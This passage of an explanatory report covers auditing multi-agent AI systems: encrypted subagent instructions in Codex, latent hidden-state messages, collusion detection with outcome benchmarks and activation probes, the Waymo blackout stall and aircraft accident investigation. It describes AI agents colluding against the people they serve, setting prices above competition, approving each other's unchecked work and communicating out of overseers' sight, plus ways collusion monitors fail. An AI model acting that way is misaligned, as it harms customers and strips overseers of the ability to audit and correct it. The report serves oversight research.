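An individual draft has no formal standing at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, and this one expires in March 2027 unless it is renewed. For now, a company can reasonably copy its fields, but can't expect partners to understand them. The OpenTelemetry conventions also leave out the text of messages by default, because it can contain personal data. An operator who installs them without changing that setting will know that one agent called another, but not what the first agent asked for.

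The draft would not help if a service refused to record what happened, or if the companies all agreed to falsify their records. Partial adoption is a more common problem. If four parties each keep usable records for 90% of their calls, and the gaps are independent, only about 66% of call chains involving all four will have complete records.

Linking records also reveals business information, because anyone who receives the full chain learns who took part earlier and roughly how large the job was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier at a company's border. This protects the agency's suppliers and customers, but an investigator then needs the agency's cooperation to trace the chain further.

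The extra computing time is less of an obstacle. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model often takes seconds to decide on an action, so few users would notice the delay.

### Encrypted instructions in Codex

OpenAI's Codex is a program that writes and edits software. Its main agent can start subagents, for example to update the tests while it rewrites the code. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged a change that encrypts the instructions the main agent gives its subagents.

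*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, a post of 27 July on Daniel Vaughan's blog about Codex, explains how Codex passes encrypted instructions to subagents. The main model writes its instruction on OpenAI's servers, which encrypt it before it reaches the developer's computer. The Codex program stores the encrypted version and forwards it for the subagent, leaving the readable text field empty. OpenAI's server decrypts the instruction when the subagent's model processes it. This applies to starting a subagent, sending it a message and giving it a follow-up task.

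The developer can still see when the subagent started, how long it ran and what it produced, including its commands and the files it changed. But if the subagent breaks a program's tests, the log looks the same whether the main agent told it to adapt the tests to a new login system, which would have been sensible, or to rewrite all the tests, which would have been too broad.

Investigators might infer the instruction from the subagent's behaviour. This is worth trying, because Nian and colleagues recovered some information about responsibility in experiments without ordinary logs. But an instruction inferred from the subagent's actions will tend to match them, so it can't reliably show whether the subagent did what the main agent told it to do. At Überlingen, investigators recovered one aircraft's advisory from the other aircraft's computer. Here, OpenAI's servers handle both ends of the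 exchange, so the developer has no second machine to check.

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends encrypting messages between agents because encrypting only the network connection leaves messages unprotected while they wait in a queue. It also recommends signing them so that the receiving agent can check who sent each one. Neither purpose requires hiding messages from the system's owner, but in Codex only OpenAI can decrypt the messages between agents.

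OpenAI had not explained the change when The Decoder published *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The Decoder considers two reasons plausible. OpenAI may want to stop rivals from training their models on the instructions, a practice called *distillation*. It may also want to protect privacy, since its API already encrypts intermediate data so that customers can send it back later without OpenAI storing a readable copy. Vaughan suggests in a blog post that OpenAI may also want to prevent attackers from tricking a subagent into revealing its instructions.

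Privacy explains why the data passes through the developer's computer, but not why the developer can't read it there. Protection against distillation explains the change better, because a paying customer could be a rival, but this is a guess about OpenAI's motives.

The main complaint is *Regression*, an issue that Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, opened on Codex's GitHub page on 13 June. He accepts encrypted delivery but wants Codex to store a readable copy of each task on the developer's computer. He also built a working version with three settings: encrypted only, encrypted with a readable copy, and readable throughout. The copy is limited to 8 KiB, or roughly 1,300 English words, so the log should show when a copy is incomplete.

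This would restore most of what an auditor needs, but a developer couldn't verify that the readable copy matched the encrypted instruction unless OpenAI's server guaranteed that both came from the same text, for instance by signing them together. It would also give the instructions to any customer who wanted to distil them, so it doesn't address OpenAI's most likely objection. A possible compromise, from Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, is to encrypt sensitive content so that a named auditor can open it. A company could then have an incident investigated without giving every developer the text.

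Accounts of OpenAI's response differ. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, reports that an OpenAI contributor declined the change because the protocol was still in development. According to the post of 27 July, the issue was still open and had received no official response. Both accounts can be true if the contributor wasn't speaking for the company.

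In July the encryption was compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but the smaller Luna still used readable messages. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had apparently returned GPT-5.5 to readable messages after a period when developers couldn't turn encryption off. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) adds that a change on 14 July also removed the task text from the list of running agents. OpenAI has released newer models since, so an auditor should test the installed version by starting a subagent with a harmless, distinctive task and searching the log for the task's wording.

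To work around the encryption, developers can use a model with readable messages, or run Remizov's version and maintain it themselves. They can also instruct the main agent to write each task to a file before delegating it, but the agent may skip this step or write something different from what it sends. A script that logs every delegation will capture only encrypted text, but it could still show that an agent started 40 subagents for a job that normally needs three.

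Vaughan's post treats the missing text as a breach of the EU AI Act's logging rules, but those rules cover high-risk uses, which don't include most software development. The stronger objection is practical: OpenAI's customers need agent logs to audit what Codex did, for example when a subagent deletes the wrong file. OpenAI itself describes keeping logs for this purpose.

### How one model's internal state enters another

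A key would make the Codex instructions readable because they exist as text somewhere, but a latent message was never text. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector called a *hidden state*. To write a word, the model turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and discards the rest of the information in the vector. A second model that reads the word has to compute its own hidden states from scratch.

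Developers can skip the words by pausing the receiving model at a chosen layer and combining its hidden state with the sender's:

h_new = f(h_sender, h_receiver)

The function f can be as simple as replacing one vector with the other. A second method passes the receiver the sender's *cache*, the vectors a model stores to avoid reprocessing earlier text. A third gives the receiver the sender's hidden states in place of the usual word vectors. Two copies of the same model can often use each other's vectors directly. Different models generally need a trained translator, such as h′ = Wh + b, where training sets the table of numbers W and the vector b.

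One attraction of sending hidden states instead of tokens is that they can carry more information. *Beyond tokens* estimates that a token can carry about 15 bits and a hidden state about 40,000. For example, a vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 40,960 bits.

That comparison overstates how much information latent messages usually carry. If the sender computes its hidden states deterministically from 200 tokens, the states can contain no more information than the tokens, which is at most 200 × 15 = 3,000 bits. The main benefit of sending the states is that the receiver doesn't have to repeat the sender's processing of those tokens.

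In experiments, models that exchanged internal states instead of text were more accurate and used less time or computing. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) had one model pass its cache to another through a trained translator. The pair was about 3 to 5% more accurate than models exchanging text, and about twice as fast. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) linked several agents through their hidden states and caches, with no extra training. It reported accuracy up to 14.6% higher than a single model's, but only a few per cent higher than that of agents exchanging text. It also reported 71 to 84% fewer output tokens and answers about four times as fast. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) combined hidden states at one layer and improved on text by up to 27%, using less than a quarter of the computing.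 These experiments mostly used small open models on benchmark questions, so the gains may be different for large models doing long tasks.

### Storing a message nobody can read

An operator has to save latent messages before anyone can audit them. A single 40,960-bit vector takes about 5 KB, but caches are far larger. If a mid-sized model has 32 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, its cache grows by 131 KB per token. A 1,000-token message then takes 131 MB, about as much as six seconds of the lidar data in the earlier example. The same message in English would take around 4 KB.

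Saving everything needed to regenerate a message often takes less storage than saving the message itself. This includes the text the sender read, the exact versions of both models and of the translator, the layer where the vectors entered, and any random seeds. The operator should test this early by regenerating a few messages and comparing them with the originals. Important messages are worth storing in full, because the operator can't regenerate them if a supplier withdraws the sender's model.

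### Decoding and probing

An auditor can try to decode a latent message into words. The simplest way is to pass the vector through the model's own output layer and see which words it makes most likely. This is quick and works best on vectors from the last few layers. Natural language autoencoders, the trained describers introduced earlier, produce full sentences but often invent details. A describer trained on a model's ordinary hidden states may do even worse on vectors that a translator has altered for another model.

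The auditor can test the English description by giving it to the receiver in place of the vectors. If the receiver performs as well as before, the description has probably captured what mattered for that task. If performance drops to what it was without any message, either the description is missing something the receiver used, or the vectors helped the receiver for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

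A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's vectors to detect one property, such as whether a message contains a customer's address. To build this probe, an auditor needs examples of messages with and without addresses, and has to keep some out of training to test the probe. Researchers also train probes to detect collusion.

Only a probe's accuracy on held-out messages is informative. A linear probe on vectors of 2,560 numbers can nearly always sort 500 training messages perfectly, even if somebody assigns the labels by tossing a coin, because it has more adjustable numbers than examples. The auditor should also train a second probe on coin-toss labels. This probe should do no better than chance on held-out messages. If it does better, those messages have probably leaked into the training data.

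A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the address, but the receiver may not use it. The probe could still be enough for a privacy audit, since the sender has passed on data it should not have shared. To explain what the receiver did, the auditor has to change the vectors and check whether the receiver's behavior changes.

### Replacing the message

The most direct test is the swap described earlier, which gives the receiver a message meant for another task. A few more comparisons make the result easier to interpret. The figures below are invented, with 400 questions in each row.

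| What the receiver gets | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No message | 60% |
| Random numbers of the same size | 61% |
| A message about a different question | 71% |
| The right message | 73% |

Of the 13 points gained between the first and last rows, 11 also appear when the message is about the wrong question. The vectors may give the receiver general information, such as what kind of test it is taking, or may simply put it into a state in which it works better. A developer who compared only the first and last rows would attribute all 13 points to communication.

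The remaining 2 points may be due to chance. With 400 questions per row, the difference between the last two rows has a standard error of about 3.2 points if each row uses different questions. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 4,000 questions per row. Using the same questions in every row usually reduces the number needed, because hard questions then affect every row equally.

This result would show that the message's content hardly affected the number of correct answers. The channel could still be unsafe, because the content could affect something the test didn't measure. Suppose two agents negotiate with a supplier, and an auditor suspects that the first is passing a confidential spending limit to the second. Accuracy on benchmark questions won't reveal this. A better test is to run the first agent twice, once with a limit of €300 and once with €500, and then swap the two messages.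 If the second agent's offers follow the message instead of its own instructions, the vectors carry the limit and the second agent uses it.

The two runs should differ only in the limit. If the €500 run also involved a different product, the offers could change for that reason. Replacement vectors can also be too unlike the receiver's normal input, as with the lidar scans with a pedestrian-shaped hole, and might then disrupt the receiver regardless of what they encode. Swapping real messages between nearly identical runs avoids most of these problems. The auditor should also swap messages between two runs with the same limit, which should change very little.

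Replacement tests require access to both models' internals and the ability to rerun the models. A customer who uses a latent channel through a company's API will normally have neither, so the contract has to require the provider to run the tests or let an outside auditor run them.

### Keeping agents to language

A company could avoid these problems by requiring its agents to communicate in words, but people might still not understand the messages. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes an experiment by the company Emergence, first reported in the Guardian, in which agents lived together in simulated towns. Within days they were using shorthand that nobody had taught them. They used one phrase, "the ledger remembers", more than 5,000 times to warn that others would consult the record of an agent's actions. People who read the transcripts could not understand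 much of the surrounding conversation at first.

Such drift is still easier to deal with than vectors. Investigators worked out what the phrase meant by reading how the agents used it. An operator can also measure drift by regularly giving a sample of messages to someone who hasn't followed the conversation and asking what the sender wants done. If the answers stop matching what the receiving agents do, the operator can require plainer wording or move important details into fixed fields.

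For most business tasks, language seems worth using even though it is slower and less accurate than latent messages. In the 2025 experiments, latent messages improved accuracy over text by a few per cent in two cases and by more in the third. The gain in speed was larger, but it applies only to the time the models spend computing. If a purchase takes 2 minutes of model time and 30 minutes waiting for a manager's approval, making the models four times faster cuts the total from 32 minutes to 30.5.

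Latent messages are easier to justify when one operator runs both models, the task is short, and people can read the inputs and outputs. The pair is then similar to one larger model, whose internal vectors nobody reads either, and an auditor can test it as a single system. This reasoning fails when the two models run on behalf of different people, because the message between them may be the only evidence of the requests one model sent the other.

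Whatever the operator chooses, latent messages should never authorize an action. The operator can keep permissions, spending limits and approvals in readable records, and have ordinary software check every tool call against them. If the recorded limit is €300, an agent that receives a vector amounting to "spend €5,000" still can't exceed it. The check won't reveal why the agent tried, but the refused call gives an investigator a time and a message to start from.

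## Detecting coordination that nobody authorised

A spending limit can stop one agent from overspending, but several agents can each stay within their limits and still work together against the people they serve. For example, three purchasing agents might agree to favour one supplier, and each order would still pass every check. To establish unauthorised coordination, an auditor has to show that the agents acted together and that nobody with the authority to do so had instructed them to.

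### Four explanations for the same pattern

Suppose the pricing agents of two hotels on the same street both raise their rates by 10% one evening. A company that owns both hotels may have ordered the rise. The agents may have agreed on it in messages, without their owners' knowledge. Each may have learned to follow the other's published prices without exchanging messages. Or both hotels may rent the same pricing program, which raised rates for a nearby concert. All four causes would produce the same price record, but ending the pattern would require a different change in each case.

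| Explanation | What connects the agents | Change that should end the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered cooperation | An instruction from someone entitled to give it | Withdraw the instruction |
| Collusion | Messages, for an end their principals did not set | Block the messages |
| Tacit coordination | Each agent can see what the others do | Hide the others' actions |
| Shared software | Nothing, except the same program and similar inputs | Give one agent a different program |

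Cooperation that someone ordered is the easiest kind to check, because the records should contain the instruction. For example, when two airliners exchange messages and one climbs while the other descends, they are coordinating as their designers intended.

Researchers define collusion in different ways. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) say that a group colludes if its members have communicated and all take an action that harms others. They count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so their definition includes much of what economists call tacit coordination. An auditor does better to separate tacit coordination from coordination through messages, since only the second leaves messages to find. Ideally, Rose and colleagues would also require that the agents stop the harmful action when someone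 removes the messages, but they drop this condition in practice because testing it requires running the agents again.

None of these definitions requires proof of intent. Reid and colleagues likewise use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying that the agents intended to collude.

### The robotaxis that stalled together

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions across the city. The Voice of San Francisco reports that data Waymo gave the state regulator show 1,593 stoppages. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.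 But Waymo says that only about 800 of its cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, one of them at the substation.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why the cars stopped. Every car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. As the outage went on, they requested confirmation faster than the assistants could answer, and the cars waited where they were. Someone watching from above might have suspected that they were following a common command.

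Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Suppose they were all on duty and each request took one minute, so they could answer 70 a minute. Few cars would wait long at 60 requests a minute, but at 80 the queue would grow by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take more than four minutes to reach an assistant. The request figures are invented, but a moderate rise in demand can produce a sudden, city-wide stop in this way.

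The stall is mostly a case of shared software, since every car followed the same rule and Waymo's account mentions no messages between cars. But a single car at a dark signal, with assistants free to answer, would have paused briefly and driven on. The cars delayed each other by queuing for the same assistants and by physically getting in each other's way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others and that treating each car as independent could make such a jam hard to clear. An auditor who tested the cars one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

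Outsiders could check Waymo's explanation if they had the times at which each car asked for help, got an answer and moved off. If a car left soon after the answer, the queue for help had held it up, and if it stayed, something else had, such as another car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January Waymo would not publicly give the regulator the number of stalls or a timeline. At a city hearing in March, the company still would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it had for each assistant. Waymo's account is plausible and nothing published contradicts it, but it comes only from the company.

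Waymo's fix was an update that gives every car information about power cuts so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests. But the update also adds another rule that all the cars share, so a mistake in it would affect them all at once.

### Comparing prices with a benchmark

An outcome test requires no access to messages or software. The auditor estimates what independent agents would have achieved and measures how far the actual result is from that. For sellers, economists often use profit:

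Δ = (π − π_comp) / (π_cartel − π_comp)

where π is the actual profit, π_comp the profit under competition and π_cartel the profit if the sellers acted as one company. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. If competition would yield €100 a day and a cartel €150, sellers who make €140 score 0.8. The test is only as good as the benchmark. If costs had fallen and the competitive profit was really €130, the same sellers would score 0.5.

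*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises a study in which Calvano and colleagues (2020) applied this measure to simulated sellers. The sellers could see past prices but could not send messages. They used Q-learning, a form of trial and error in which a program keeps updating its estimate of how well each price pays off in each situation. They typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its price in response, and both prices rose again over the next few rounds. This response is the best evidence of tacit coordination, because a simple failure to learn to compete would not explain why sellers punished a price cut and then returned to higher prices. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour, far more than would be practical for most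 real sellers.

Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had them set prices in repeated simulated markets, and they quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Harmless-looking differences in the instructions had a large effect. In the original experiments, agents charged less, though still above the competitive level, when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents' concern about price wars was part of the reason. A shop owner could therefore raise prices with a phrase that a lawyer would be unlikely to notice, so an auditor should obtain the exact prompt and run the agent with several rewordings.

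Coordination can show up in which products each seller offers, as well as in high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models sold several products and chose how much of each to supply, and total supply set the prices. They divided the market between them without instructions to collude or any direct means of communication. An auditor should therefore also check which sellers have stopped selling which products.

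The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing behaviour that a switch to software would cause. Most of the changes fell around the time the software became widespread. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways such as being better managed, so the researchers used adoption by the brand's headquarters, which is less likely to reflect conditions at a particular station.

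In an earlier working paper, Assad and her co-authors report that adoption raised margins by 9% on average at stations with local competitors, but did not change them at stations without any. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did. These percentages apply to the margin, not the pump price. If a station earned 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about 2.2 cents a litre, or €1.12 on a 50-litre tank.

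The pattern rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that the software merely helped each station predict demand. If that were all it did, a station with no competitors should have gained too, as should a lone adopter. It mattered that both stations used software. The two programs may have learned not to undercut each other, or a shared supplier may have coordinated them. Harrington (2024) points out that many German stations used software from the same company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, discuss how a supplier can coordinate its customers even if they never contact each other. With the suppliers' customer lists, an investigator could compare pairs of stations that used the same software with pairs that used different software. A rise only in the first group would point to the supplier.

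### Measuring departure from a shared goal

Agents inside a company are supposed to cooperate, so competitive behaviour can't serve as a benchmark. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a team's result with the best result it could have achieved. The agents schedule meetings, share out software tasks or move patients and supplies between hospital departments. Each task has a formula that scores the team's result and credits part of the score to each agent.

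*Regret* is the shortfall from the best available result. The team's regret is the best possible team score minus the actual one. An agent's regret is how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while the other agents' choices stayed the same. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. In this invented example, the auditor suspects agents A and B of colluding.

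| Agent | Score | Best score open to it | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 2 |

A and B have an average regret of 1 and the others have an average regret of 3, so the coalition advantage is 2. C did worst relative to its options, perhaps because A and B had talked it out of a better task. But C may simply have chosen badly, so the method compares the result with a control group.

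To test whether agents collude without being told to, Nakamura and colleagues gave two of them a private channel but no instruction to misuse it. In the control group, all the agents used one public channel. A separate language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The team tested 19 models, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts telling the pair to maximise their joint score.

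| Share of the 19 models | Ordinary prompts | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 57.89% (11) | 78.95% (15) |
| Message rating rose by at least 1 | 10.53% (2) | 78.95% (15) |

The top left figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any rise at all. If the private channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more of 19 would do so about one time in three. Fifteen or more would do so only about one time in a hundred, so the result for the instructed pairs is much stronger. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having another channel. In one of their examples of an unprompted private message, an agent proposes that the pair avoid choosing the same task, which would be good teamwork if everyone could read it. A fairer control would give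 the pair an extra channel that the whole team could see.

The strongest reason to use this method is that agents' messages often don't match their actions. Some agents planned to collude and then mostly made ordinary choices, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked harmless. Someone who read only the messages would have accused the first group and cleared the second. The action score also works when nobody can read the messages, as with latent messages.

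It does require a formula for the team's goal, which few companies have written down. The auditor also needs to choose which groups to suspect, because a team of eight agents contains 247 possible groups of two or more, and if the auditor tries them all, some will show an advantage by luck. It helps to start with agents that have unusual power. In the hospital simulation, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. Auditing the private channel also reduced collusion in the tests, as did checking agents' claims against shared records instead of taking another agent's word.

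### Looking inside the agents

In a study first published in April 2026, Rose and colleagues trained a probe to recognise collusion from a model's activations. A committee of four agents discussed a decision, such as which of two patients should receive a liver, and then voted. In some runs, two of the agents had secret instructions to steer the vote. The probe gave each agent a score, and the researchers combined the four scores in several ways. The simplest method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which works best if exactly two agents are colluding.

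The method perfectly separated colluding from honest groups in held-out committees on all four models tested, with an AUC of 1.00 (0.5 is guesswork). The researchers then applied it without retraining to a card game in which one player passed information to another through ordinary-looking table talk. With the best way of combining the scores, the AUC was 0.99 to 1.00 on every model. A Claude model that read the conversations caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples of the probe's training data.

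The results were weaker on six other tasks, including code review and news writing. With the alarm set to go off in at most 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs. The perfect score on the card game is also uncertain, because the test included only 20 honest games. A detector that raises no false alarms in 20 games could still have a long-run false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

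In all these tests, someone had told the agents to collude. To test the probe without such an instruction, Rose and colleagues used a setting in which two agents check each other's work. A software fault limited the length of the agents' messages, so neither could see enough to verify the other's work, but they sometimes approved it anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. The agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of those rounds, so a person reading the transcripts would have missed nearly all of them.

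The probe transferred only partly. Two of the five ways of combining the scores reached AUCs of 0.728 and 0.638, and the other three did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues also leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement. They counted a round as collusive if even one agent behaved this way, although their own definition requires at least two. Two copies of a model that tends to approve work it can't check would leave the same record, which would make this another case of shared software. One test would be to have an agent review the same work when no one will review the agent's own work. If it approves just as often, the approvals are not an exchange of favours.

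### What the probes were reading

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) casts doubt on the near-perfect results. Mohsin and Rahman reused the committee scenarios and added a code-review task, for nearly 4,000 episodes in all. They identified three ways earlier tests made detectors look better than they were.

The first is timing, because the earlier study scored the committees after the vote, when the outcome was already in the data. After the vote, a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option has an AUC of 0.990 without looking inside any model. Before the vote, the same rule detects nothing. Language models that read the discussion scored 0.97 after the vote, but only 0.67 when they had to judge before it.

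The second, more serious problem is that a probe could succeed in the earlier tests by detecting the instruction to collude, because every colluder had received one and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe of the published type could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUC 0.46). A second published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from normal. Its code was not available, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

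They then trained a better probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.00). But when they removed the instruction from the model's input and rescored the same messages, the AUC dropped to 0.61. On the code-review task and on two other models, it dropped to between 0.75 and 0.80. Removing the instruction also makes the probe's input unlike its training data, which could explain some of the drop, though another probe kept more of its accuracy after the same change.

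The third problem is with the comparison to monitors that read the conversation. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the secret goal before the vote. A program given every member's public position in every round caught just 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A probe that beats text monitors on such cases may do so only because it has access to evidence that the conversation doesn't contain, rather than because it judges evidence better.

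These findings cast doubt on the perfect committee scores of Rose and colleagues and the reported success of AcMAS. Mohsin and Rahman did not test the card game, but the same doubt applies because only the colluders had instructions there too. Rose and colleagues ran a version of the coin-toss check, in which a probe trained to tell apart two random halves of the honest agents failed, as it should. But neither half had been told to collude, so the check could not show whether a probe was detecting instructions. The partial transfer to uninstructed agents stands, and a probe that mainly detects instructions would probably do badly on those agents.

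Some signal remains after the corrections. Mohsin and Rahman gave another group of agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to join in. Because joiners and refusers had the same instruction, a probe trained to tell them apart can't rely on it, and the probe still scored 0.73 after the instruction was removed. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version caught 45% of attempts, and more training examples didn't help. In a further test, they trained a colluding goal into the models and left it out of the prompts. The stronger probe ranked these agents almost perfectly (0.995), but at its original alarm setting it also flagged 21 to 28% of honest runs. The probe trained on choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs.

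These results come from fairly small open models, and one person wrote all the scenarios. Still, a probe that detects an instruction is useful when the operator can't see the instruction, for example because an attacker hid it in a document the agent read. An alert means the agent may have received such an instruction, and someone has to check whether the agent followed it.

Text monitors are also worth keeping. On a separate set of episodes, where agents colluded openly without being told to, a simple word-counting program scored 0.89, while the stronger probe did no better than chance.

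### Why most alerts are false

Collusion is probably rare in most systems, so even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms, as with fabricated reports between cars. Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 is collusive, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of honest episodes. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 are collusive and the detector catches 95. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998. Only 95 of its 2,093 alerts are right, or about 4.5%. In general, the share of correct alerts is

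pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of episodes that are collusive, r the share of those the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe trained on choices would raise 45 correct alerts and 999 false ones. The share of correct alerts, 4.3%, would be about as high as before, but the probe would miss more than half of the collusion. For half the alerts to be correct, a detector that catches 95% of collusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of honest episodes. Mohsin and Rahman used 3,894, so a 0.1% rate would mean about four false alarms.

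Adding a second test helps far more than slightly improving the first. Suppose the auditor runs another test on the 2,093 flagged episodes, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes. It flags about 90 of the 95 real cases and only 40 of the 1,998 false ones. About 69% of the remaining alerts are correct, but the auditor misses five more real cases.

A second test, like a second remote assistant, helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it repeats half of the first test's false alarms, 999 remain and only 8% of the alerts are right. This would happen with two probes that both react to an instruction, because an agent that refused the instruction would set off both. A probe and a test of actions are a better pair, because an agent that refuses usually acts normally. The auditor can check for shared mistakes by running both tests on the same honest episodes. If each has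 a 2% false-alarm rate and their mistakes are unrelated, about 4 episodes in 10,000 should be flagged by both. If 100 are, the second test adds little.

The most informative second test is usually to run the episode again with one thing changed. This is too expensive for 100,000 episodes but may be affordable for 2,000, or for the few that matter most. Suppose the three purchasing agents choose the favoured supplier in 18 of 20 re-runs with their messages to each other intact, and in 3 of 20 with those messages blocked. Then the messages almost certainly produced the pattern, and the auditor can start reading them. If the agents still choose that supplier in 17 of 20 re-runs with messages blocked, the auditor should next hide each agent's orders from the others, and then replace one agent with a different model, since the agents may only share their model's preference for the first supplier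 on the list.

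## Investigating aircraft and robotaxi accidents

Rerunning an episode with one thing changed requires the records, the software and the right to use them. International rules give investigators who are independent of both the airline and the regulator a right to the evidence after an airline accident. In robotaxi accidents, the operator usually holds all the evidence.

### The rules for aircraft

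The rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, the UN aviation agency. The country where an accident happens runs the investigation. Its investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator approved the aircraft and licensed the crew and may have made a mistake in doing so. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline.

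The lead investigator controls the wreckage and the recorders. Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the investigation's only purpose and separates it from any proceedings about blame. It also restricts the release of cockpit voice recordings and witness statements for other uses, on the theory that people speak more freely to someone who isn't building a case against them. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible. A country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to reply.

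In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates these accidents. According to slides by NTSB (2022), it has been separate from the Transportation Department since 1974, has just over 400 staff and has no regulatory power. It gets technical help through its *party system*, in which it invites organisations whose products or staff were involved to lend it engineers. The engineers join groups led by NTSB investigators, and each group studies one subject, such as the recorders. The parties help to collect facts and may submit their own conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis without them, and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

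Parties to an NTSB investigation can't send lawyers or insurers, and they can't publish what they learn without permission. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released details. Tesla said it had already decided to leave.

The obvious weakness is that the manufacturer knows the most about the machine and has the most to lose. In an airline investigation, the airline, the engine maker, the pilots' union and the regulator may also take part, which partly offsets this because they don't share the manufacturer's interests. A robotaxi company usually builds the driving software, runs the cars and employs the remote assistants, so there may be no other party that understands the system.

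The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but it publishes the replies and rates them. Koopman lists six recommendations since 2015 on vehicle automation and related technology for which the NTSB rated the replies of NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, or its parent department unacceptable.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when it pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. Less than three minutes later it did it again. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, many of them when they were thrown against the ceiling. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

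The Australian Transport Safety Bureau led the investigation, with representatives from France, where Airbus is based, and the United States, where Northrop Grumman had made a suspect component. Data from the flight recorder soon showed that one of the three units that measured the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude had begun to put out brief false values, or *spikes*, about two minutes before the first dive. Some of the spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The true angle was about 2 degrees, but the spikes were about 50 degrees. A very high angle normally means that the wing is about to stall, so the flight control computers pushed the nose down.

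Airbus had planned for bad readings. If one unit's reading strayed from the middle of the three values for more than a second, the computers ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. For a shorter deviation, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to live data. A single spike was therefore harmless, but if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers treated it as a valid reading.

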